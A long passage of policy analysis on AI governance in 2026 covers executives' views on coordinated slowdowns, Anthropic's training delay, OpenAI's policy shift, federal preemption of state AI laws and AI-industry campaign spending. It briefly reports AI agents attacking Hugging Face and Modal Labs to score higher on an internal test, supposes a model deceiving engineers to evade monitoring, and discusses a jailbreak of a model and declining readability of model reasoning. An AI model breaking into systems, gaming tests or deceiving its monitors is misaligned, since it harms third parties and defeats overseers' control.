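None of the executives who replied said how much slower development should be or when the slowdown should start. Their replies are good evidence that they would value a joint slowdown, but don't show whether they would accept the same one. In July, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis were still proposing different oversight bodies. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Altman wanted an American-led international forum that could certify countries as well as companies, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whereas Amodei and Hassabis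 had started with national bodies.

David Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture". This is a poor test because, in the game, even companies that sincerely want a joint slowdown would refuse to slow down alone.

#### The November delay

Anthropic then partly did what Sacks had asked. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei announced that the company had delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment, though smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved, and said it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

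The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, about a fifteenth of the length of the delay. The estimate depends on the assumptions in a model of AI progress, but a small effect is plausible when one company postpones one training run while its smaller experiments and its competitors' work continue.

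The delay shows that a company can slow down a little without losing everything, so the choice is less stark than in the game. It also supports Amodei's claim that coordination matters, since even a noticeable sacrifice by a company may give the world very little extra time.

### Beliefs about the danger

There is only poor evidence that people who expect powerful AI soon want stricter rules. At Davos in January 2026, Amodei expected systems that could match Nobel laureates in many fields by 2026 or 2027. Hassabis put the chance of human-level AI by the end of the decade at 50%, according to dig.watch's *The Day After AGI* (2026). Yet both later asked for tests that could keep a model off the market.

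Jensen Huang of Nvidia is a clearer counterexample. He thinks AI with general human-level ability has already arrived. *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) quotes him as wanting AI companies to "run as fast as they can". Legg, who doubts it has arrived, says capabilities must not get ahead of safety.

Developers' positions more closely match their beliefs about who can control the danger. Amodei thinks competition makes companies cut corners, while Zuckerberg thinks it makes them careful. "People won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them", Zuckerberg wrote in a post, where he argued that legal liability also keeps companies careful (Kitson (2026), in *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*). He added that a company worried about safety could pause on its own, according to The Express Tribune's *Zuckerberg pushes back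 against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

Zuckerberg also worries about a different danger, that a few companies and governments will control the future. In July he presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as protection against this (Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026)). To someone with that view, a government-assisted pact among the leading laboratories would make the main risk worse, so he could sincerely value joint slowing at 1.

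His argument about customers works for some failures, since a business will stop paying for an agent that deletes its files. But in July the victims were Hugging Face and Modal Labs, and the agents were trying to score higher on an internal test, which involved no customer who could leave OpenAI. Liability is a better answer because the victims can sue, though they can recover only as much as the developer can pay.

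Executives also have a reason to profess beliefs that suit their companies. Amodei and his co-founders at least acted on theirs early, leaving OpenAI to start Anthropic in 2021, when they had no commercial lead to protect. Amodei has not always favoured slowing down. He writes that a pause made little sense in 2023, because studying the models of the time would have taught researchers about as much as studying bacteria would teach psychologists. Outsiders can check this reason for his change of mind, which makes it more credible than a bare statement of concern.

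### Place in the race

Slowing down would preserve the leader's advantage, so a company that is ahead might want everyone to slow down and a company that is behind might object. Barmann (2026), in *You Know Who Doesn't Want the AI Race to Slow Down*, reads Zuckerberg's opposition as an attempt to keep Meta from being held back while it catches up. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, similarly notes that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei asked for it to slow. Anthropic had just had two profitable quarters and was preparing to sell shares to the public.

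Amodei's essay offers some support for this reading. He says that coordinated pacing would let developers do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and Anthropic had the most advantage to preserve. He saw AI accelerate during the same summer that his company was doing very well, and either could have changed his mind.

The explanation fits the other companies less well. OpenAI was losing ground to Anthropic and still backed pacing, although a slowdown could have left it in second place. Musk's laboratory was even further behind, and he agreed within an hour. If the explanation is extended to say that companies which are behind may also support a slowdown to hold back the leader, it predicts both support and opposition from them and can't be tested.

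Competition explains much better why companies do not act alone. DeepMind researchers Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan argue that competitive pressure may weaken companies' incentive to keep their models' reasoning readable, and that regulation could help. Today's models often write out part of their reasoning in words people can follow, which lets a developer see if a model is planning something it shouldn't. Shah and Dragan found a worrying decline in the readability of this reasoning in OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to 凤凰网.

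This is the same dilemma on a smaller scale. If a less readable design makes models more capable, each company may be tempted to adopt it, and then none of them can monitor its models well. A rule against such designs could be easier to agree on than a general slowdown. Shah and Dragan think that developers who build readable reasoning into their models could keep making them more capable, so each company would give up less under this rule than under a slowdown. Even a company that valued a general slowdown at only 1 might support it.

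### Customers, advertising and open models

Anthropic sells mainly to businesses, which trust its models with their code and records. A bank choosing a model would probably value an outside evaluator's approval, and a law requiring these evaluations would help Anthropic sell to cautious customers. Meta earns nearly all its money from advertising. Its users pay nothing and rarely ask how it tests its models, so the same evaluation would help its sales less.

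However, companies that depend on advertising do not always oppose rules. Google also earns most of its money from advertising, yet Hassabis proposed a test that would start as voluntary and could later become compulsory. Google's large cloud business, which sells AI to companies, may give it some of Anthropic's incentives. Selling to businesses also creates mixed incentives, because customers want a safe model but also the best one available, and a long delay might send them to a competitor.

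Open-weight releases explain Meta's caution about some rules better than advertising does. A compulsory test before release could stop Meta from giving a model away. The explanation works less well for a slowdown in training, which would affect open and closed models alike. It also fits OpenAI's position poorly. OpenAI mostly sells closed models, yet it opposes using frontier safety rules to restrict open ones, and Axios described Altman as trying to occupy both sides of the divide.

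The business-model explanation is most convincing for Nvidia. Slower training could mean fewer chip orders, and Nvidia makes money whichever laboratory wins, so a race among its customers is good for its sales. Nvidia would also bear much less blame than a developer if a model caused harm.

### Who controls the company

Ordinary shareholders would have trouble forcing Anthropic to move faster, because its trust elects most of the board and its founders control most other votes. Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk...* (2026) adds that each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their equity and can do so without losing that control. They will then personally lose less money if they use their control to slow the company down.

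This arrangement probably made the November delay easier. Amodei announced it eleven days after the shares began trading, when the directors of an ordinary company might have worried about the share price. Protection from shareholders lets leaders act on their beliefs about AI, but it does not determine those beliefs. Zuckerberg, who is also well protected because he controls most of the votes at Meta, used that freedom to reject a coordinated slowdown.

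Altman seems to think ownership matters too. In September he said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and could do it better as a private company. Anthropic went public two months later with its founders in control. The two companies limited shareholders' influence in different ways, which suggests both saw that influence as a possible obstacle.

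### Pressure from staff

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading laboratories published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that more than 1,200 people had signed within two days, according to Axios. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, but did not yet ask anyone to slow down. They argue that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world has no way to slow everyone at once. This reasoning closely follows the two-company game.

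Amodei and four other founders of Anthropic signed the statement, as did OpenAI's chief scientist and chief research officer. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. At these two companies, the statement reflected a view that much of the leadership already shared, so it was not simply pressure from below, and it may have been aimed mainly at Washington.

Meta is a better test of whether staff can change a company's position. Its chief AI scientist, Shengjia Zhao, and its director of alignment and risk, Summer Yue, both signed, but Zuckerberg still opposed a coordinated slowdown seven weeks later. He may not have felt much pressure, since only 62 of the signers on the day of publication came from Meta, compared with 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI and 191 from Google.

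#### Brockman's second $25 million

OpenAI's staff had a clearer effect on its president, Greg Brockman. Leading the Future, a super PAC that opposes state AI laws, had announced that he and his wife Anna would give it $50 million, half in 2025 and half in early 2026. Some employees saw this personal gift as an attempt by the company's leaders to block regulation.

On 1 June, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, showed employees a preview of the blog post in which the company distanced itself from outside political groups, according to *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026). Ten days after OpenAI published the post, its president, Greg Brockman, wrote to employees on Slack. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) quotes him as saying he felt "terrible" that the super PAC he and his wife had funded had become such a distraction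 for staff. The couple had given it $25 million and had "no plans to donate more at this time".

Outsiders learned of this only when The New York Times obtained the message and reported it on 30 September. Meanwhile, in July, some employees had jointly pledged over $200,000 to a competing super PAC, the Guardrails Alliance, according to Stan. This was less than 1% of what the Brockmans had already given, so the pledge mattered mainly as a public protest.

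The Guardrails Alliance credited pressure from inside and outside OpenAI for the reversal, and Brockman's message supports the claim about pressure from staff. الإمارات اليوم's *خوفاً من نزوح الكفاءات إلى "أنثروبيك* (2026) linked the reversal to a fear of losing talented people to Anthropic. This is plausible because few people can do frontier research, and a rival with a better reputation for safety can recruit them. But Brockman may have had doubts before June, since the second gift was due in the first quarter and had not arrived when he wrote. In a May interview, he had said that he did not agree with all of the group's spending.

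Staff influence also has limits. In October, OpenAI fired three safety and alignment researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni. In their letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they deny any wrongdoing and say the dismissals left former colleagues afraid to speak. The letter gives one side of a disputed case, but it does show that Jasmine Wang, whom it credits with coining the term "pacing", lost her job within weeks of Altman publicly adopting the idea. The three asked OpenAI to keep Altman's promise to embed outside evaluators, and worried that the company might use their firing as an excuse to cut back such work.

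Jacob Coxon left Anthropic days before Amodei's essay, accusing the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" (Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*). His departure may also have affected when Amodei published the essay, but it can't have been the source of the idea, because Anthropic had called for a way to pause together three months earlier.

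### OpenAI's change in 2026

OpenAI is the best test of these explanations because its position changed a lot in a short time. In 2025 it proposed a voluntary federal partnership that would free developers from state safety rules. By June 2026 it wanted mandatory federal duties, and by September it wanted shared standards for when development should slow or stop.

Much else about OpenAI stayed the same. Altman still ran the company, and it still sold access to closed models. It still preferred federal law to state law, wanted to spare startups and open-weight models, and did not want a federal agency to block releases. Because OpenAI's business model and who controls it did not change, they are unlikely to be the main causes of the change in its position. They may help explain why it did not accept a power that could keep its products off the market.

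| 2026 | What happened around OpenAI | What OpenAI or its leaders did |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April and May | Anthropic revealed that Claude Mythos could find and exploit hidden software flaws; Illinois moved towards a law with audits | Endorsed the Illinois bill, audits included |
| June | Staff objected to Brockman's political giving | Proposed mandatory federal duties; Brockman said he had no plans to give more |
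| July | OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face; laboratory staff published their statement | Paused model training after the attack; Altman talked publicly about pacing |
| September | OpenAI's Astra showed a jump in capabilities; alarm spread in Congress | Backed four more California bills; promised to embed outside evaluators |

Neither the Hugging Face attack nor the government's restrictions on Claude Fable 5 can have started OpenAI's shift toward binding rules. OpenAI had endorsed the Illinois audits and proposed mandatory federal duties before it disclosed the attack, and the restrictions came about ten days after the proposal. The restrictions, and a later intervention over OpenAI's own GPT-5.6, may still have strengthened its wish for predictable rules.

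Politics best explains the events of the spring. California's law was already in force, New York had enacted its own, and Lehane argued that large states would regulate regardless of what the industry wanted. OpenAI would now face rules even without a federal law. In terms of the game, the states had already bound both companies to some duties, so a similar federal law would add little burden and might replace several state laws with one. A company could support it without becoming any more worried about AI.

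That reasoning is less convincing for the summer. State disclosure laws did not require OpenAI to pause training, and the pause delayed its work. Altman described the attack as the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". Almost any company would stop to investigate after its own agents broke into other businesses, so the pause alone proves little about his beliefs. But he also began to say that society might need time to adapt to new capabilities, which goes beyond fixing one company's security.

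By September, either fear of its own models or fear of a political crackdown would alone have given an AI company good reason to support moderate rules. Lehane cited the recent jump in capabilities when he endorsed more state bills. In the same month, OpenAI delayed Astra's launch to strengthen its safeguards, according to Gibson (2026) in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments*. But Berkowitz suggested that putting safety first in public might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Members of Congress were pressing for action, and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to make the most advanced AI illegal.

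The most likely explanation is that politics first made binding rules easier for OpenAI to accept, and that the summer's capabilities and accidents then made slowing down seem more valuable. Staff pressure clearly affected Brockman's donations, but there is no comparable evidence that it led to the June proposal. Rivalry with Anthropic probably made employees' complaints harder to ignore, but it does not explain why OpenAI would support a slowdown while it was behind.

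Political alarm may fade faster than the technical problems do, which would help show whether OpenAI is motivated more by fear of its own models or by politics. Fear will look like the better explanation if OpenAI keeps its evaluators and continues to support shared limits after Congress has lost interest, and politics will look like the better explanation if it returns to asking for voluntary partnerships, as it did in 2025.

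## State law, federal law and the fight over preemption

OpenAI wants Congress to replace the same state laws that made federal duties easier for it to accept. Nearly everyone in this dispute says they want a national standard. They disagree about preemption, in which federal law displaces state law, because its effect depends on what Congress puts in place of the state rules.

### A floor, a ceiling or a void

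A federal rule is a floor if states may add to it and a ceiling if they may not. If Congress blocks state rules without passing its own, the result is a void. For example, California requires developers to report a critical safety incident within 15 days, and New York will require a report within 72 hours once its law takes effect. If Congress set a 15-day deadline as a floor, a developer covered by both state laws would still have to report within 72 hours. If the deadline were a ceiling, the developer would have 15 days everywhere. In a void, it would not have to report at all. Anthropic's June framework proposes 15 days, so adopting that deadline as a ceiling would weaken the rule in New York and Illinois.

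Preemption divides the parties more than any single duty because it can change every duty at once. Parties with opposite aims can also both support it. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz both want Congress to govern frontier development, but OpenAI wants mandatory tests and audits, while Andreessen Horowitz has proposed little more than a label listing five facts. Replacing SB 53 with OpenAI's plan would make the rules stricter, while replacing it with Andreessen Horowitz's would nearly eliminate them.

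*The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, would let Congress preempt state rules only on the specific functions it takes over, such as catastrophic-risk testing, and only after passing a law with government-set standards, tests before release and a procedure for stopping dangerous models. Compliance would not protect a developer from state lawsuits. Anthropic's position is similar, but its framework doesn't guarantee outside testing before release, so it might not meet the group's conditions.

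### SB 53 displaced before federal testing exists

Suppose Congress passes a law, effective 1 March 2027, that requires CAISI to test frontier models and bars states from regulating their development. CAISI then needs 18 months to hire experts, obtain secure computers and write its tests. In October 2027, engineers at a large developer find that a model used only internally has been deceiving them to get around monitoring, in a way that materially raises the risk of a catastrophe.

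Under SB 53, the company would have 15 days to notify California's Office of Emergency Services. If it had also ignored its own published framework, the Attorney General could sue it for up to $1 million. The new federal law would not require the company to notify anyone. CAISI's tests would begin in September 2028 and might cover only models intended for public release.

The slow tests are only part of the problem. Preemption would remove California's disclosure and reporting duties, but no government testing, because the state never required any. Congress could copy those duties into federal law from the first day, since developers already write the documents and reporting requires no new scientific methods. A careful bill would replace the duties immediately and leave any state testing rules in place until CAISI was ready.

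On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that came fairly close to this. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes its main terms. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would publish safety frameworks much like California's. Trahan's office said that the three state frontier laws would be "federalized" and that state attorneys general could still enforce the standards. Penalties could reach $1 million a day, so a 30-day violation could cost $30 million. In California, the same lapse would cost at most $1 million if a court counted it as one violation.

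California's residents would therefore lose less than the word "preemption" suggests, and might even gain. But the legislature would lose the power to respond to surprises, because the draft would displace state laws on AI development for three years. If California's Department of Technology recommended in 2028 that the law should cover smaller companies, legislators might have to wait until 2030 to act. Illinois would probably lose its audits before the first one took place, though Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the draft would require federal audits twice a year.

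It is also unclear exactly which laws the draft would displace. The clause covers laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model, but not laws on its use or deployment. SB 53 contains duties that arguably fall into both groups, because a developer assesses a model while building it and publishes a summary when releasing it. Roll Call notes that the bill does not distinguish between "federalization" and preemption. Courts would have to decide which parts of the state laws survived, perhaps after years of litigation.

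### One national market and the only law in force

Developers sell the same model across the country, so a strict law in one large state can determine what people in the other 49 can use, even though those people can't vote there. A startup may also struggle just to learn what 50 legislatures require.

But laws can differ without conflicting. A developer can obey both California and New York by reporting every incident within 72 hours, and the three frontier laws share most of their definitions. The national-market argument is therefore fairly weak against the present laws. It would be much stronger if states could block a model's release. If New York banned an open-weight model that California allowed, the developer could comply only by withholding the model from everyone, because New York could not keep out copies downloaded elsewhere.

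Caleb Knapp of the Alliance for Secure AI, which campaigns for federal and state safety laws, argues in *Congress needs an AI framework now* (2026) that the feared patchwork "bears little resemblance to reality" because the leading states are setting a de facto national standard. He is right about the three frontier laws, but Andreessen Horowitz complains about a much larger group of state AI bills. Knapp's examples include a New York law that makes advertisers disclose AI-generated performers, and states could easily write incompatible rules of that kind. Congress could reasonably preempt some of those laws and leave SB 53 in place.

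The best argument for leaving California's law alone is that no other frontier law is in force yet. Giving it up for a better federal law would mean relying on a Congress that has not passed any frontier law. Brad Carson, who leads Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Roll Call that the draft turns the state floor "into a federal ceiling" and that state legislators have been a backstop while Congress stalled.

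Congress can also copy from state laws. The House draft's $500 million threshold and its definition of catastrophic risk closely follow SB 53. If Congress had blocked state AI regulation in the summer of 2025, Newsom could not have signed SB 53, and the House would have had much less to build on.

### The moratorium and the December order

In 2025, Congress came close to banning state AI regulation for ten years without setting federal rules to replace it. Republicans had put the ban into President Trump's main tax and spending bill.

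Amodei opposed the ban in a New York Times article that June. The Hill's *Anthropic CEO* quotes him calling it "far too blunt an instrument". He wrote that without a federal plan, the ban would leave the country with neither state action nor "national policy as a backstop". But he thought the ban's motives were understandable, and he proposed a federal transparency standard that could supersede state laws once Congress adopted it. Anthropic later took a stricter version of this position, under which a strong federal regime may displace state rules on the same functions.

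On 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Forty state attorneys general from both parties had written to Congress against it. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had negotiated a shorter version with Senator Ted Cruz of Texas but abandoned it, warning that it could let technology companies keep exploiting children.

On 11 December 2025, Trump tried to curb state AI laws by executive order. Because an executive order cannot repeal a state law, it directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify those it considered too onerous. It also called for a legislative proposal for Congress that would leave state child safety laws in place. New York and Illinois still completed their frontier AI laws after the order.

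Andreessen Horowitz shared the order's goals and had unusual access to the people who could achieve them. Two months later, Bloomberg Law reported, citing current and former aides, that White House officials and senior Republican congressional aides used Collin McCune, the firm's chief lobbyist, as a sounding board. The report makes it plausible that the firm influenced the order, but it describes the firm's access in general and does not show that the firm wrote the order or persuaded Trump to sign it.

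### Early access and the withdrawal of Fable 5

The firm's allies disliked Trump's next major order on AI. On 2 June 2026, he set up a voluntary process for developers to give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. He had declined to sign an earlier version that allowed 90 days. *Trump signs executive order for AI testing*, a post on the forum LessWrong, includes an assessment that the order was a significant loss for the wing of the administration associated with David Sacks, because the shorter review gave that wing only a very small concession.

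The order includes a clause denying that it authorises any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls, which restrict the supply of sensitive technology to foreigners, to get two Anthropic models off the market. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, Commerce told Anthropic to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by switching both models off for all customers.

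Officials had already asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. They were apparently worried that a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, might give unapproved users access to Fable 5's hacking abilities. Amazon had reportedly found the jailbreak. One official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government strengthened its own security. Anthropic restored the models on 1 July, after 19 days.

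OpenAI then had to change its plans too. On 26 June, it released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose identities it had shared with the government. Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. The administration cleared OpenAI for a broad release on 8 July, according to Axios. Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen their own early users. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report republished by ChinaTechNews, found that officials were now making that choice, although a White House official denied that the government approves releases.

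#### Whether this is licensing

Adam Conner, who runs technology policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in Lawfare that the Trump administration has created a de facto licensing system (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*). He makes the case in more detail in an article for the think tank, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepts that no single step amounts to licensing. But officials have decided who may use a model first and when the public may have it. OpenAI received the government's request just after seeing what had happened to Anthropic, and a company that expects punishment for refusing a request has little choice.

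Conner's description fits what OpenAI did, because the company held back a product until officials agreed, as it would if it needed a licence. He worries mainly about the absence of the published standards and the way to appeal that ordinary licensing would include. He imagines an administration secretly giving the Republican National Committee early access to a powerful model before an election and refusing it to the Democrats.

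People with different politics reached similar conclusions. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, describes the June order as the start of an involuntary preapproval regime. Transformer, a publication that favours government oversight of dangerous models, said such a regime may be necessary but called this one arbitrary, because officials acted after the release and without formal tests. Conner himself concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and Congress may need to give presidents a temporary power to restrict a model.

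The argument is better supported for June and July than for the rest of the year. The administration reportedly finalised its early-access framework in August but did not publish it, and The Information reported in November that officials were still refusing to release details, so outsiders cannot tell whether companies needed approval for later models. Conner points out that they also do not know which models the framework covers or whether developers may share those models with other governments. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the dangerous details of the tests classified but publishing the threshold that brings a model under review, which would be a sensible partial remedy.

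None of this displaced state law. Anthropic remained subject to SB 53 while Fable 5 was unavailable, but SB 53 only requires disclosures and does not govern whether a company may sell a model. Developers therefore had to guess what the federal government would let them release, even though the state rules on what they had to publish were written down.

### Would developers rather have a statute?

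PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026) reported in late June that parts of an industry that had heavily backed Trump were longing for regulation like President Biden's. Axios' *AI+ Government* called the administration's case-by-case interventions a "shadow AI policy" that created major uncertainty for companies.

Anthropic and OpenAI had already asked for mandatory federal rules before 12 June, so the restrictions can at most have strengthened their support for such rules. The restrictions may partly explain why OpenAI supported the audits in a House bill in September, but the attack on Hugging Face and the growing alarm in Congress came between the two and may also have contributed.

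A statute could easily delay developers more than the present system does. Suppose each new model has a 1 in 4 chance of a surprise withdrawal that lasts 19 days, as Fable 5's did. The average delay is then 4.75 days per model. If a law instead made every model wait 30 days for a test, a company that cared only about sales would prefer the law only if a day of surprise withdrawal hurt it more than six times as much as a day of planned waiting. That is possible, because a withdrawal breaks products that customers already depend on, while a company can schedule a launch around a test. A company on good terms with the White House may expect a lower chance of withdrawal, and would then have less reason to want the law.

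A statute would also have to limit officials' existing powers. If Congress created a test before release but left export controls unchanged, a developer could wait 30 days, pass, and still have its model restricted the following week. Conner wants court review and public disclosure to apply to any restriction on a model, whatever legal authority officials use. Developers who want predictability should probably care about such a clause at least as much as about preemption.

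### Congress in 2026

The Obernolte-Trahan draft drew immediate opposition over preemption. Tech Times reported that House Democrats rejected it within hours and that labour unions and consumer advocates opposed it. Americans for Responsible Innovation ran advertisements in Trahan's home state. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that on 23 July the sponsors introduced a smaller bill, the FRONTIER Act, taken from the larger draft.

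The new bill would require audits, incident reports and assessments of catastrophic risk, with heavier duties for larger developers. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Obernolte as promising developers "clear rules of the road". According to the sponsors' summary, the standards would be uniform and avoid a patchwork of state regulations. Standards cannot stay uniform if states keep adding to them, so splitting up the draft did not end the disagreement over preemption.

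Meanwhile, Cruz, who had championed the moratorium in 2025, was negotiating a stricter bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and John Thune, the majority leader. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises Reuters' reporting on the terms. Developers would have a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain unsafe models, and companies could challenge its decisions in federal court. The bill would also override state AI laws.

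This would be a ceiling, but a much higher one than SB 53. The duty of care resembles the one in the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, and none of the three state laws contains a blocking power. A supporter of state regulation could reasonably accept the exchange if the final text were as strong as the description. But the negotiators had published no text and were still arguing over who would run the tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators also disagreed about how far the bill should go, even though it was the most likely route to a law that year.

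By the end of September, the talks had stalled. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck", the session between the November election and the new Congress, and added, "I'm frustrated by that" (Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

Other senators tried to get around the negotiators. In 2025, Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced a bill to require testing before deployment. After the September alarm about AI, they pressed congressional leaders for a vote on it (Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). On 29 September, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, sought unanimous consent to pass a bill that would make government review of frontier models mandatory, but one Republican objected. The Senate did pass two of Warner's less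 contentious bills, on cybersecurity in health care and customer service at the tax agency (Belmore (2026), in *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Trump and the six technology executives signed their voluntary accord the same day.

| Measure | What it does or would do | Latest status, early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ten-year moratorium | Stop states from regulating AI | Removed by the Senate in July 2025 |
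| December 2025 executive order | Challenge state AI laws in court | No sign of a lawsuit against a state by June 2026 |
| June 2026 executive order | Give government early access to frontier models | Framework finalised in August but not published |
| FRONTIER Act | Set uniform national duties, including audits | Introduced in the House in July; not law |
| Cruz-Klobuchar proposal | Create a duty of care and blocking power; override state laws | Talks stalled in September; not law |
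| Hawley-Blumenthal bill | Require testing before deployment | Sponsors sought a vote in September; not law |
| Warner's bill | Make government review mandatory | One senator blocked it in September; Warner promised to keep trying |

Any bill that Congress does not pass before its term ends on 3 January 2027 will have to start again in the next Congress, where Democrats will control both houses.

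### How much the industry shaped the outcome

The moratorium's defeat suggests that lobbying does not decide fights over preemption. In 2025, Google, OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz all wanted Congress to displace at least some state AI laws. Republicans controlled the White House and both houses of Congress, and Anthropic was the main frontier developer arguing against the moratorium, which still lost by 98 votes. Amodei's article cannot explain much of that margin, since state officials from both parties had their own reasons to protect their powers. Knapp reports that more than 250 state lawmakers were still opposing federal efforts to override their laws in the summer of 2026.

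Child safety probably did more to limit preemption than catastrophic risk did. Blackburn gave it as a reason for abandoning the compromise in 2025, and Trump's December order made an exception for it. Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI both leave room for states to protect children. But child safety bills also competed with frontier legislation for the Senate's time. Cruz cancelled a committee session on frontier AI before the August recess to focus on them.

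Party politics explains much of the stalemate. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported in mid-September that Trump remained opposed to regulation, which makes a strong bill risky for Republicans. Many Democrats do not want to trade state laws for a weak federal one. Both parties are also split internally, as Hawley's support for mandatory testing shows. Senate procedure gives each group several chances to stop a bill, and a single objection stopped Warner's.

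The industry's influence is much easier to trace in the content of the laws than in the fate of the moratorium. Anthropic proposed an early version of SB 53's revenue exemption, and New York and the House draft later adopted California's $500 million figure. New York dropped its audits under heavy industry pressure. Illinois kept its own with support from Anthropic and OpenAI, so legislators there could show that compliance was acceptable to two of the main companies they were regulating. These examples don't prove that developers always got what they wanted.

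Andreessen Horowitz's access to the White House has gained the firm less than its critics might expect. The administration shared its dislike of state laws and formal licensing, but when a particular model frightened officials, they took it off the market within days. Investors have had more success avoiding new federal law, although they are only partly responsible for that, and without such a law SB 53 stays in force. Supporters of state regulation can accept this stalemate because it preserves the laws they already have. Opponents of a mandatory federal standard only need the talks to fail. The developers that want one have a harder task, because a majority in Congress must agree on both the duties and the preemption clause.

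## Campaign money in the 2026 elections

Both camps also tried to influence who was elected to Congress, and two networks of campaign groups did most of the spending. The founders of Andreessen Horowitz and Greg and Anna Brockman provided nearly all the disclosed money for Leading the Future, which wants a single national AI framework that overrides state laws. Anthropic and its staff are the best-known backers of Public First, which wants states to keep their laws until a strong federal one can replace them.

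### The two networks

A super PAC is a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates. It mostly buys its own advertisements and reports its donors and spending to the Federal Election Commission (FEC). The Leading the Future and Public First networks each have a lead super PAC that collects money and an arm for each party that spends it. Leading the Future's arms are Think Big, for Democrats, and American Mission, for Republicans. Public First's are Jobs and Democracy PAC, led by former Democratic congressman Brad Carson, and Defending Our Values, led by former Republican congressman Chris Stewart.

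Each network also has a 501(c)(4) nonprofit, named after a section of the U.S. tax code. Leading the Future has Build American AI, and Public First has Public First Action. These nonprofits can keep their donors secret. They leave a public record in federal elections only if they buy campaign ads or give to a PAC, as Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* explains.

When Leading the Future launched in August 2025, it promised to "oppose policies that stifle innovation", Fortune (2025) reported. In a statement quoted in The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount*, it called the claim that it opposes regulation "flat wrong" and said it wanted a transparent national framework. According to an article posted by Rep. Lieu's office, both networks support some guardrails and agree on matters such as protecting children online. They disagree mainly over preemption.

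### Company money and personal money

| Donor | Whose money | Recipient | Amount |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marc Andreessen | Personal | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Ben Horowitz | Personal | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | Personal | Leading the Future | $25 million |
| Perplexity, an AI search company | Company | Leading the Future | $100,000 |
| Anthropic | Company | Public First Action | At least $20 million |
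| Dario Amodei | Personal | Public First | $1 million |
| Five other Anthropic employees, April to June 2026 | Personal | Public First | $2.15 million |

By 31 March 2026, Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans had given $75 million of the $75.5 million that Leading the Future's lead committee had raised, according to Transformer's *Leading the Future* (2026). Joe Lonsdale, the Anthropic investor who criticised the company's policy push, also backed the network.

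OpenAI is not among the disclosed donors. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of a spending tracker run by the writer Molly White, groups personal gifts under the donor's company, so readers could easily mistake the Brockmans' $25 million for OpenAI's. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) also counts companies and individuals together in its estimate that the industry gave over $180 million to super PACs and secretive nonprofits. The distinction matters because OpenAI endorsed Illinois's law while its president's money was funding a network that wants to override such laws.

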